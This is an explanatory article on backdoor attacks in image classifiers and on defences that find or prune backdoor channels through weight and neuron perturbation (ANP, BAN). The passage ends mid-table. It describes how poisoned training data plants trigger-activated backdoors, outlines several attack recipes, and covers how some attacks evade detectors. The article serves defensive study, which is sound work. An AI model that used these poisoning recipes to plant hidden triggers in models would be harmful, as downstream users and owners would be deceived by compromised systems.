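# Sensitivity to weight and neuron perturbation as a marker of backdoor channels in convolutional networks

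## Backdoors, channels and two kinds of sensitivity

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network so that the network gives an output the attacker chose whenever a trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a sticker, a faint pattern or a slight distortion of the whole image. Without the trigger, the network works as its owner expects. Most backdoor research studies image classifiers, which are usually convolutional networks that process an image through layers of many parallel channels.

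Channels that carry a backdoor often react more strongly than their neighbours, and two groups of researchers used this to find and remove them. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, changed a network's parameters slightly and measured how far its outputs moved. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, computed from the weights alone how strongly each channel could react to a change in the input image. Both groups then switched off the channels that stood out. "Sensitivity" therefore refers to parameter changes in the first paper and to image changes in the second.

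### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration of such a backdoor in *BadNets*. They pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop signs in a set of US traffic-sign photographs, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained a detector on the originals and copies together. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies, so a customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have seen little sign of a problem.

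The standard recipe has stayed close to this. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes an attacker who picks a few training images at random, adds the trigger, changes their labels to a target label and puts them into the training set. The poisoned images may show a frog, a truck and a cat, all labelled "airplane", with only the trigger in common. Detecting the trigger is therefore the easiest way for the network to predict the label they were given.

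In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor using only about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000 face photographs. The network then identified more than 90% of faces carrying the trigger as the person they had chosen.

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate, in Turner and colleagues' definition, is

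$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

where $x$ is a test image, $y$ its true class, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger, $f$ the network and $t$ the target label. The condition on the right leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway.

CIFAR-10, the small-image benchmark used in most experiments on this subject, has 10,000 test images, 1,000 for each of ten classes. Suppose the target label is "airplane" and the network classifies 9,400 clean images correctly, so clean accuracy is 94%. If the network labels 8,910 of the 9,000 images from other classes as airplanes once the trigger is added, attack success is 99%. A network without a backdoor might label 90 of those images as airplanes through ordinary error, or 1%, so a successful repair doesn't have to reduce attack success to zero.

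The score excludes real airplanes because counting them would inflate it. If the same clean network recognised 950 of the 1,000 triggered airplanes, including them would raise its score from 1% to 10.4%, even though it has no backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves this exclusion out of its formula, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses. Zheng and colleagues state that they exclude the target class.

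The attack described above is all-to-one, meaning that every triggered image is given the same label. In an all-to-all attack, each class is given a different wrong label, usually the next one in the list, and the attack succeeds when the network outputs that label. The network still has to identify the true class to output the right wrong label, so attack success tends to stay below clean accuracy. Zheng and colleagues' all-to-all network on CIFAR-10 had 94.60% clean accuracy and 93.89% attack success, while their all-to-one network had 100% attack success.

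### Channels, neurons and pruning

A convolutional layer slides small filters, each a block of weights, over its input. At every position, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the input values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a grid called a feature map. A channel is one filter together with its feature map.

Strictly speaking a neuron is a single cell of that grid, and Gu and colleagues use the word in this way: all neurons in a channel share one filter. Papers on pruning mostly call the whole channel a neuron. This is loose but convenient, because nobody can change the weights of one cell without changing them for the rest. Wu and Wang write the output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$ as

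$$h_k^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{w}_k^{(l)\top}\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)} + b_k^{(l)}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)}$ holds the outputs of the previous layer, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the neuron's weights and bias, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative values with zero.

Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights in a ResNet-18, the 18-layer network used in most of these experiments. That total matches 4,800 convolutional channels, including those on the shortcut connections, plus ten output units for ten classes. An average neuron thus has more than 2,000 weights. Choosing which neurons to keep, rather than which weights, means making 4,810 choices instead of 11 million, and they give this as the reason their method needs very few images.

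Most modern networks insert a further step, batch normalisation, between the filter and the nonlinear function. For each channel it computes

$$\hat{z} = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{s} + \beta$$

where $z$ is the filter's output and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel's values. During training these two come from the current batch of images; a finished network normally uses stored averages. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are learned, one pair per channel. The scale sets how widely the channel's values spread and the shift sets where they centre.

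Normalisation complicates any experiment that changes weights. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 1.1 increases a freshly computed mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so normalisation cancels the change. Wu and Wang therefore alter the normalisation's scale and shift. Zheng and colleagues merge the normalisation with the filter and treat the two as one linear operation.

Pruning a channel means setting its weights or its scale to zero. The channel then gives the same output for every picture, with or without a trigger, so it passes no information about the picture to later layers. Pruning also removes any useful function the channel had.

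Pruning makes sense only if a backdoor sits in a limited number of channels. Gu and colleagues found early evidence that it can. In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 100 and then retrained the network's final layers for Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered signs was 30.8%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. The multiplication also lowered accuracy on clean signs, from 74.9% to 59.4%.

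### The attacks that recur

Eleven attacks turn up again and again in the experiments.

- BadNets stamps a fixed patch on images and changes their labels.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into the image $x$ as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, and changes the label.
- In the Trojan attack, as Zheng and colleagues summarise it, the attacker designs a trigger that strongly activates a few chosen neurons and then retrains the network.
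- The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues poisons only images of the target class and leaves the labels alone. It first makes those images harder to classify, so that the network relies on the trigger.
- SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class, with labels unchanged.
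- Refool, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, overlays reflections like those in a window pane, again on correctly labelled images.
- The input-aware attack, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a generator that makes a different trigger for each image; a trigger made for one image is meant to have no effect on another.
- Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warp the whole image very slightly, and train the network to ignore other warps.
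- SSBA, from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, hides a text string in each image as invisible noise, which differs from image to image.
- Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, optimise the trigger so that it points into the target class, and poison as little as 0.05% of the training set without touching a label.
- Adap-Blend, from Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, trains with weakened pieces of a blended trigger, keeps the correct label on some of the triggered images, and uses the full trigger only at test time.

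Some attacks have several names, and some names have more than one meaning. IAB and IAD both mean the input-aware attack. CLA, CLB, CL and LC all mean the label-consistent attack, but "clean-label" also refers to the whole family of attacks that leave labels correct, which includes SIG, Refool and Narcissus. SSBA is the same as ISSBA, Blend as Blended, and Adap-Blend as Adaptive-Blend. BadA2O and BadA2A are the all-to-one and all-to-all forms of BadNets. Some authors use "Trojan" for backdoors in general, but in the pruning papers' results it means the specific attack listed above.

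Backdoor attacks are much harder when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Turner and colleagues applied the plain BadNets patch to target-class images only, and even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The network could classify those images by their content, so it relied little on the patch. The clean-label attacks therefore either obscure the content or, like Narcissus, build a trigger that resembles that content.

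The attacks also differ in how much access the attacker needs. SSBA, Narcissus and Adap-Blend only require the attacker to add images to someone else's training set. The input-aware attack and WaNet assume the attacker runs the whole training process and hands over the finished network.

### Sensitive to what?

The first kind of sensitivity is how much the network's output changes after a small change to a neuron's parameters. The second is how much a channel's own output changes when the input image changes. Wu and Wang use the first and Zheng and colleagues use the second, and the two measures can identify different channels.

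In a toy example, two channels each multiply an input of 1 by a weight and pass the result through a second, outgoing weight to a class score. Channel A has weight 10 and outgoing weight 0.01, and channel B has weight 0.5 and outgoing weight 4. Raising A's own weight by 10% increases its output from 10 to 11 and the score by 0.01. Raising B's by 10% increases its output from 0.5 to 0.55 and the score by 0.2. If the weights are restored and the input is raised by 1 instead, A's output increases by 10 and B's by 0.5. B is therefore twenty times as sensitive as A when measured by how much the score responds to a weight change, but A is twenty times as sensitive as B when measured by how much the channel's output responds to an input change.

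There is some reason to expect both kinds of sensitivity in the same channels of a backdoored network. A trigger is often a small change to an image, yet it changes the classification, so something in the network has to respond strongly to the trigger and also strongly affect the output. But the response could also build up across many channels and layers, without any single channel looking unusual. Whether it does has to be tested, and may depend on the attack.

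Zheng and colleagues argue that their kind of sensitivity is closer to the essence of a backdoor, because a trigger acts through the input. That seems right, but their measure leaves out what later layers do with the channel's output, which Wu and Wang's measure includes.

For checking such measures there is a more direct quantity, which Zheng and colleagues call the trigger-activated change. For channel $k$ in layer $l$ and a set of test images $\mathcal{D}$ it is

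$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(T(x)) \right\|_2$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's feature map for image $x$, and $T$ adds the trigger as before. The trigger-activated change is the distance between the channel's feature maps for an image with and without the trigger, averaged over all the images. For example, if adding the trigger to one image changes a map of four cells from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 3, 4), the distance is 5. If the distance for a second image is 7, the trigger-activated change over the two images is 6.

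Larger maps have more cells to add up, so the figure is best compared between channels in the same layer. It also measures only a channel's response to the trigger, and a channel could respond strongly without influencing the label.

### What the defender has to work with

A defender cannot compute the trigger-activated change or the attack success rate, because both depend on $T$ and only the attacker knows the trigger. Researchers can report both because they planted the backdoors themselves.

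The defender in these papers has a trained network from a third party and no access to the training data. Wu and Wang allow the defender a small set of clean images, typically 500, or 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, while Zheng and colleagues allow none. Both defenses require reading and changing the weights, so a customer who can only query a network on someone else's server can't use them.

An older approach is to reconstruct the trigger first, but Wu and Wang point out that this becomes harder as triggers grow more natural or vary from image to image. With a few labelled images, the defender can measure clean accuracy before and after pruning. The comparison can reveal damage from pruning, but not whether the backdoor is gone or whether the network had one to begin with.

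## Small changes to neurons bring out the target label

Adding a faint pattern to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, if the pattern is computed to maximize the classifier's error. Wu and Wang applied the same idea to neurons, searching for small changes to a network's parameters that would cause many errors on clean images. Networks with a backdoor made more errors than a network without one, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target label, although no image contained a trigger.

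### Searching for a harmful change

Each neuron gets two numbers, δ for its weights and ξ for its bias. Both are relative changes, so δ = 0.1 makes all the neuron's weights 10% larger. The perturbed neuron's output is

$$\sigma\big((1+\delta)\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u} + (1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ holds the outputs of the previous layer. A neuron's weights all grow or shrink together, so its filter keeps its pattern and only the strength of the response changes. For the 4,810 neurons of a ResNet-18 this gives 9,620 numbers to choose, which in practice multiply the batch normalisation's scales and shifts.

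The search chooses all these numbers at once:

$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta},\boldsymbol{\xi}\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_V}\big((1+\boldsymbol{\delta})\odot\mathbf{w},\ (1+\boldsymbol{\xi})\odot\mathbf{b}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $\mathcal{D}_V$ is the defender's set of clean images, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on them, which is high when the network gives the correct classes a low probability. The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each neuron's parameters by that neuron's factor. The perturbation budget ε limits how far each factor can be from 1. With ε = 0.4, for example, each factor must lie between 0.6 and 1.4.

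Under this objective, a single set of factors has to raise the average loss over the whole clean set, whereas an attacker who perturbs images can compute a new pattern for each image. The objective also contains no target label, so a cat that the network mistakes for a dog can raise the loss as much as one it mistakes for an airplane.

Wu and Wang solved the problem with projected gradient descent, the usual method for finding adversarial images. It starts from random values within the budget, computes how a small change in each value would affect the loss, and moves the values slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It then brings any values that exceed the budget back within it. They ran 300 steps with a step size of 0.001. The method finds a harmful perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so the error rates are lower limits on the damage possible at each budget.

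### Three networks and two controls

The experiment began with three ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10: one benign, one with a BadNets backdoor triggered by a 3×3 checkerboard in the bottom right corner, and one with an input-aware backdoor. Both backdoors targeted the label "airplane". The BadNets attack reached 99.97% success at 93.73% clean accuracy, and the input-aware attack reached 98.49% at 93.89%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed either backdoor.

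All three networks made more errors as the budget grew. At any given budget, both backdoored networks made more errors than the benign one, and most of the images they got wrong were classified as airplanes. The benign network's errors tended towards a class that no attacker had picked, such as "cat".

Benign networks perturbed in this way also spread their errors unevenly over the nine wrong classes, so a concentration of errors on one label does not prove that a network has a backdoor. In the backdoored networks, the errors appeared sooner and were more concentrated on the attacker's label.

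Class imbalance was another possible explanation. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the BadNets attack relabels 5% of the images in each of the nine other classes as airplanes. This moves 250 images out of each class, leaving 7,250 labelled "airplane" and 4,750 in every other class. A network trained on this data might tend to predict "airplane" whenever it is perturbed, even without a backdoor.

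To test this, Wu and Wang replaced the mislabelled images with the same number of real airplanes from another labelled collection. The class sizes stayed at 7,250 and 4,750, but the data now contained no trigger and no wrong labels. A network trained on this set had almost the same error rate under perturbation as the original benign network, and it labelled far fewer images as airplanes than the BadNets network did.

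They also tested SIG, a backdoor that keeps the classes balanced because it changes no labels. They added its wave pattern to 80% of the training airplanes. The SIG network still had higher error rates than the benign networks, and again most of its errors were misclassifications as airplanes.

Unequal class sizes therefore don't explain the effect. The SIG result is also evidence against the idea that the 2,250 wrong labels in the BadNets data made the network brittle, because SIG's data has no wrong labels. SIG does distort its target class, though, since only one in five training airplanes was free of the wave. Training a network on 2,250 wrong labels without a trigger would be a more direct test.

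### How a silent neuron could wake

Wu and Wang explain this by assuming that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images, with outputs close to zero until the trigger appears. A suitable change to the parameters could then have the same effect as the trigger.

Suppose a neuron's weighted input on a clean image is 0.5 and its bias is −0.6. The sum is −0.1, and since the nonlinear function replaces negative values with zero, the neuron is silent. A trigger that raised the weighted input to 2 would make it output 1.4. With a budget of 0.4, the search can enlarge the weights by 40% and shrink the bias by 40%, which gives

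$$1.4 \times 0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.70 - 0.36 = 0.34$$

The neuron now fires without a trigger. It starts to fire at the perturbation budget where the two terms cancel, so $0.5(1+\epsilon) = 0.6(1-\epsilon)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09.

The same calculation works for any positive weighted input $a$ and any bias $-c$ with $c$ greater than $a$. The neuron wakes once ε exceeds

$$\frac{c-a}{c+a}$$

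A neuron with a weighted input of 0.1 and a bias of −0.9 needs a budget above 0.8, so some dormant neurons are much harder to activate than others. If the weighted input and the bias are both negative, no budget below 1 is enough, because multiplying negative numbers by positive factors leaves them negative. Such a neuron can activate only if its input changes. As Wu and Wang note, shrinking a negative term still raises the sum, but the output stays at zero until the sum becomes positive.

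A neuron's input usually changes, because the search perturbs earlier layers too, and relative changes multiply from layer to layer. A signal that increases by 40% in each of five layers ends up 5.4 times as strong. The search can also weaken neurons that support the correct class by multiplying them by 0.6.

This explanation also accounts for how a search with no information about the target label could find it. Suppose the newly active neuron's output of 0.34 feeds the airplane score through a weight of 5, adding 1.7 to that score. If an image's true class had led "airplane" by less than 1.7, the network now labels the image an airplane. The adjustment raises the loss on cats, ships, trucks and every other non-airplane class, which together make up nine tenths of the clean images, and lowers it only on real airplanes. Changing an ordinary neuron, such as one that responds to wheels, affects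 fewer images and so raises the total loss less.

### Is it the channels or the last layer?

The arithmetic shows that activating dormant neurons could produce the observed errors, but not that it did. Wu and Wang perturbed every neuron at once and reported the network's predictions, so their results don't identify which neurons were responsible.

Later work points to the last layer as another possible source of the bias towards the target label. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a test that skips the earlier layers and feeds random numbers straight into the network's head, the final part that turns features into a class. In a backdoored network, the output is more likely to be the target label, or the responses are abnormally concentrated. Since the test bypasses all the convolutional channels before the head, some of the bias must come from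 the head itself.

A plausible reason comes from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which works out how poisoned images change the last layer during training. Each poisoned image pushes the target class's weights towards the features that the trigger produces and raises that class's bias. Several of the networks it examined had unusually large weights for the target class, while a ResNet-18 with a Blended backdoor had ordinary weights for that class but the largest bias of any class.

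The two explanations are compatible, since a backdoor channel activated by the perturbation can change a prediction only if it strongly influences the target label's output. But if the bias toward the target label comes mostly from the last layer, the convolutional channels that react most to the perturbation may not be the ones that detect the trigger, so a defender could not rely on this reaction to find them. Testing this would require measuring individual channels, for example by comparing each channel's reaction with its trigger-activated change.

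Benign networks also make errors under perturbation, so they must contain sensitive neurons too, although Wu and Wang found them much less sensitive. Wu and Wang suspect that backdoored networks likewise contain sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor. Their pruning method tests whether removing sensitive neurons removes the backdoor. The perturbation experiment itself supports a narrower conclusion about whole networks, and it is based on five networks that share the same architecture, dataset and target label.

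### The smallest weight change that alters an output

Some sensitivity is unavoidable, as a more general theory makes clear. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, asked how small a change to a network's weights can be if it has to alter the output in a specified way. For a change confined to a single layer $N$ they derived an exact answer:

$$\Delta W_N^* = D\,Z^{\dagger}$$

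$Z$ contains the activations that enter the layer, $D$ is the amount the layer's output has to move for the network to reach the desired result, and † marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised form of division for matrices. For a single image, $D$ and $Z$ are vectors $d$ and $z$, and the size of the smallest change is $\|d\|/\|z\|$.

Suppose the activations entering a final layer are (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and the correct class leads the runner-up by 1. The smallest score change that ties them lowers the correct class's score by 0.5 and raises the runner-up's by 0.5, a movement of length 0.71. The smallest weight change that produces this tie has size 0.71/5, or 0.14. If the activations were twice as large and the lead stayed the same, half that weight change would be enough.

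The exact formula requires the layers after the perturbed layer $N$ to be invertible near the point in question, so that a desired output can be traced back to a single output of layer $N$. Functions that turn negative values into zero break this condition because they map many inputs to zero. Even then, the method can give an upper limit on the smallest change.

For changes spread over several layers, Evans and Tanner proved a lower limit that needs no invertibility. Any change $\Delta\theta$ that alters the predicted class must satisfy

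$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2 \ \geq\ \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L_\theta}$$

where γ is the margin, meaning the lead of the correct class over the runner-up, and $L_\theta$ is the most that the class scores can move per unit of change in the weights. In the example above γ is 1 and $L_\theta$ is 5, which gives 0.14 again. In deep networks the limit can be very cautious. For one image and one ResNet-18, with a margin of 2.55 and an estimated $L_\theta$ of about 564, it rules out a change of class for anything smaller than 0.003. When Evans and Tanner set more and more of that network's weights to zero, the class was still correct after a change of size 0.073 and wrong after one of 0.091.

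Both results hold for any network that meets their conditions, with or without a backdoor. In either case, a narrow margin or a strong incoming signal makes a prediction easier to overturn. The theorems don't imply that backdoored networks should break sooner than benign ones, or that they should misclassify inputs as the target label. Wu and Wang's evidence for both is experimental. The theory also can't provide a value for ε, because it measures the total size of a change, whereas ε limits the relative change to each neuron.

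### BAN: judging a whole network

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned the 2021 observation into a test for a defender who has one suspect network and no benign copy to compare it with. The test perturbs the neurons, separates the network's internal features into two parts, and checks whether one part sends clean images to a single label.

Xu and colleagues use the same perturbation as Wu and Wang and call it neuron noise. They search for it in 30 steps, using a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set. The noise budget is 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, 0.2 for Tiny-ImageNet, and 0.1 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They chose smaller budgets for datasets with larger images because too much noise destroys a network.

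Noise alone turned out to be unreliable. Repeating the search on the same network gave very different results, which Xu and colleagues put down to the random starting point. They therefore added a mask $m$, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the features $g(x)$ just before the classification layer $f_L$. A second optimisation, on the network without noise, finds the mask:

$$\min_{m}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big) + \lambda_1|m|$$

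The first term is small when the features that $m$ keeps are enough to classify clean images correctly. The second has a minus sign, so it lowers the loss when the leftover features classify those images badly. The last term penalises large masks. Without it, the easiest solution would be a mask of all ones, which keeps every feature instead of separating them. Xu and colleagues took the idea of a mask from an earlier detector, BTI-DBF, which they found had this fault.

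BAN then applies the noise, multiplies the features by $1-m$ to keep mainly the leftover part, and classifies the clean images again. If a large share of them receive the same label, BAN reports a backdoor with that label as its target. For all-to-all attacks, it examines the predictions for each class separately.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed mask does not always separate benign features from backdoor features, which in principle make up the leftover part. In their CIFAR-10 example, the mask has 8,192 entries, which add up to 7,898 when λ₁ is 0.7 but only 597 when λ₁ is 0.8. At 0.7 almost nothing is left over, and the leftover features have a loss of 2.24 on clean images, close to the 2.30 that comes from guessing among ten classes. At 0.8 almost everything is left over, and the loss is 0.23, so those features classify clean images well. BAN uses 0.75, which is in the middle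 of this jump. A defender can at least watch for the jump, since measuring the mask's size requires no knowledge of a backdoor.

### What BAN catches and misses

The main test used 360 networks trained on CIFAR-10, 20 for each combination of architecture and attack. Besides the attacks already described, it included BppAttack, whose trigger is a slight reduction in the number of colours in the image. The table shows how many of each 20 networks BAN reported as backdoored.

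| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Blended | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| WaNet | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Input-aware | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| BppAttack | 20 | 18 | 20 |

BAN was right about 350 of the 360 networks, or 97.22%. All ten mistakes were missed backdoors, five of them Blended. On the same networks, Neural Cleanse, an older method that tries to reconstruct a small trigger for every label, was right 60.56% of the time and missed all 60 input-aware backdoors. BTI-DBF reached 86.39% after Xu and colleagues repaired its mask. The comparison depends partly on how they set up the competing methods. For instance, the detector Unicorn reported every network as backdoored, including the benign ones, with its default settings, so they had to choose new settings.

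BAN gave similar results on other attacks. It detected 18 of 20 networks with a label-consistent backdoor and all 20 with SSDT, an attack whose trigger works only on images from one chosen class and varies from image to image. Four of the five rival methods detected none of the SSDT networks. On Tiny-ImageNet and the ImageNet subset, BAN detected all 40 networks with WaNet or input-aware backdoors.

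None of the 80 benign networks, including 20 from the two larger datasets, set off an alarm. With so few networks, that result is still statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. A rate that high would matter to a website that screens thousands of uploaded networks, most of them presumably harmless.

In a small experiment, Xu and colleagues trained two four-layer networks without convolutions, one benign and one with a BadNets backdoor, and ran BAN on both with 5,000 clean images. The backdoored network assigned 3,607 images to the target label, compared with 419 for the benign one. An even split over ten classes would give 500.

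The best evidence that neuron noise acts on the backdoor itself is a repair that Xu and colleagues tried. They trained backdoored ResNet-18 networks further on clean images, requiring correct answers both with and without the noise. Average attack success over five attacks fell from 99.32% to 2.21%, while clean accuracy went from 93.80% to 92.43%. The same training without the noise left average attack success at 38.76%.

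The results behind the average differ by attack. Ordinary further training alone brought attack success below 5% for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack. For BadNets and Blended, attack success was still 87.81% and 99.99% after ordinary further training, but adding the noise reduced it to 1.97% and 4.10%. In those two cases at least, training a network to withstand the noise also made it ignore the trigger, which is hard to explain unless the noise and the trigger act through some of the same parts of the network.

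BAN still needs clean images and takes about 56 seconds per ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues' scanner uses only the last layer's weights and biases, needs no images and takes about a millisecond. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored networks, it caught 97.17% of them and raised false alarms on 0.95% of benign ones. The two methods were tested on different networks, so these results don't show which is more accurate. They do suggest that a defender who only wants to know whether a network has a backdoor may not need to perturb its neurons.

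BAN's detection rates come mostly from attacks that were not designed to hide the backdoor in the network's parameters. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Grond, an attack that adjusts the parameters during training to make the backdoor less conspicuous there. Grond withstood five methods for detecting backdoored networks. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with BAN, tested ten defenses, including BAN, against Grond and nine other attacks. How well a defense did depended on the attack, and no defense reliably indicated how well a backdoor was hidden in general.

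## Adversarial neuron pruning: removing the neurons that react

Wu and Wang built a repair method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), on these perturbations. If small changes to certain neurons push clean images towards the target label, removing those neurons might also stop the trigger from causing that label. ANP searches for a smaller network that classifies clean images correctly both with and without perturbation, rather than scoring neurons one at a time.

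### Masks instead of yes-or-no choices

Pruning either keeps or removes each neuron, so the 4,810 neurons of a ResNet-18 allow $2^{4810}$ possible networks, too many to test. ANP therefore gives each neuron a mask, a number $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. A mask of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged and a mask of 0 removes it. Because masks can also take values in between, gradient descent can adjust them in small steps. ANP rounds them to 0 or 1 only at the end.

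ANP looks for the masks that minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{clean}}(m)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pert}}(m)$$

Here $m$ stands for the whole list of masks. The first term contains the masked network's ordinary loss on the clean images. The second contains its loss on the same images under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$L_{\text{pert}}(m)=\max_{|\delta_k|,\,|\xi_k|\,\le\,\epsilon} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

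The coefficient α balances the two losses. Wu and Wang set it to 0.2, so the perturbed loss counts four times as much as the ordinary loss.

The objective adds δ to the mask instead of multiplying the two. With a budget of 0.4, this sum scales a neuron's weights by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4 if its mask is 1, and between −0.4 and 0.4 if its mask is 0. A lower mask therefore limits how strongly a perturbed neuron can respond.

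Take the dormant neuron from the earlier example, with a weighted input of 0.5 on a clean image and a bias of −0.6. A 40% perturbation made it output 0.34. With a mask $m$, the most it can output is

$$(m+0.4)\times 0.5 - 0.36$$

which reaches zero when $m$ is 0.32. If the perturbation also strengthens the previous layer's signal by 40%, the weighted input becomes 0.7 and the mask has to fall to 0.11. At that value the neuron doesn't respond to the trigger either. The trigger raises the weighted input to 2, and 0.11 × 2 − 0.6 is still negative.

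The backdoor neuron is inactive on clean images, so lowering its mask adds nothing to the first term. Lowering the mask of a neuron that detects wheels makes trucks harder to recognise, which raises the loss with or without a perturbation. This difference should separate the two kinds of neuron.

### One round of the search

ANP starts with every mask at 1 and repeats this round 2,000 times:

1. Take a batch of 128 clean images.
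2. Draw a random δ and ξ for each neuron, between −ε and ε.
3. Compute which direction raises the loss for each of these values, and move the value by ε in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has left the range back to −ε or ε.
5. Hold the perturbation fixed and move the masks a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.
6. Clip the masks to the range from 0 to 1.

Four batches cover 500 images, so ANP goes through a set of that size about 500 times. Step 4 of the algorithm in the preprint has a misprint that sets ξ to the clipped value of δ; Wu and Wang corrected it in the conference version.

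ANP takes a single large step of size ε, whereas the earlier perturbation experiment took 300 small ones. Suppose ε is 0.4 and a larger δ raises the loss. A δ that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.5 and is clipped to 0.4, while one that starts at −0.3 moves to 0.1. Every δ ends up on the harmful side, as judged by the gradient at the starting point, and about half reach the limit set by ε. This method is crude but fast. ANP took 241.5 seconds per network on average, compared with 93.8 seconds for the same number of rounds of ordinary further training.

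After the last round, ANP removes the neurons with masks below 0.2 and restores all the others to full strength. ANP doesn't retrain the network, so the remaining neurons keep exactly the parameters they had in the backdoored network.

### What a removed neuron still outputs

ANP removes a neuron by setting its weights to zero and keeping its bias, so the neuron outputs the same value, σ(b), for every image. Wu and Wang keep the bias to avoid extra damage to clean accuracy, and they cite *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) as a precedent. *Neuron Shapley* measures how much each filter contributes to a network's performance by switching filters off in many combinations. It replaces a removed filter's output with its average over a set of images to keep the average signal reaching the next layer the same.

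A neuron's bias does not generally equal its average output. If a neuron's weighted input averages 3 and its bias is 0.6, removing the weights lowers its typical output from 3.6 to 0.6. In networks with batch normalisation, however, ANP is much closer to Ghorbani and Zou's method.

Such networks need a different version of ANP. Because normalisation cancels an equal relative change to a filter's weights and bias, the search would find that the largest permitted change to a neuron has no effect. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the technique, added the learned scale γ and shift β after the normalisation because normalising alone can restrict what a layer is able to represent. Nothing cancels a change to these two parameters, so ANP perturbs them and puts the mask on the scale:

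$$(m+\delta)\,\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{s}+(1+\xi)\,\beta$$

A removed channel passes β to the nonlinear function for every image. The normalised values average zero over the data that produced μ and s, so β is the channel's average before the nonlinear function. Keeping the shift therefore fixes the channel near its usual level. To delete the channel completely, the defender can fold the resulting constant into the next layer's biases.

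### Six attacks and 500 images

For the main test, Wu and Wang trained ResNet-18 networks on 90% of CIFAR-10's training images and drew the defender's 500 clean images from the rest. They set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4 for every attack, and compared ANP with simpler repair methods that used the same 500 images.

Fine-tuning continues training on the clean images in the hope that the network stops responding to the trigger. Its learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) starts, like ANP, from the idea that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images. It records each neuron's average output on these images, removes the neurons with the lowest averages from the last convolutional layer until accuracy drops noticeably, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. However, a neuron can have a low average output without being part of a backdoor,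 and a backdoor neuron may sit in an earlier layer. ANP examines all layers and tests what happens when a neuron becomes active.

The table gives attack success in percent, averaged over five runs, with the average loss of clean accuracy in the last row.

| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.02 | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
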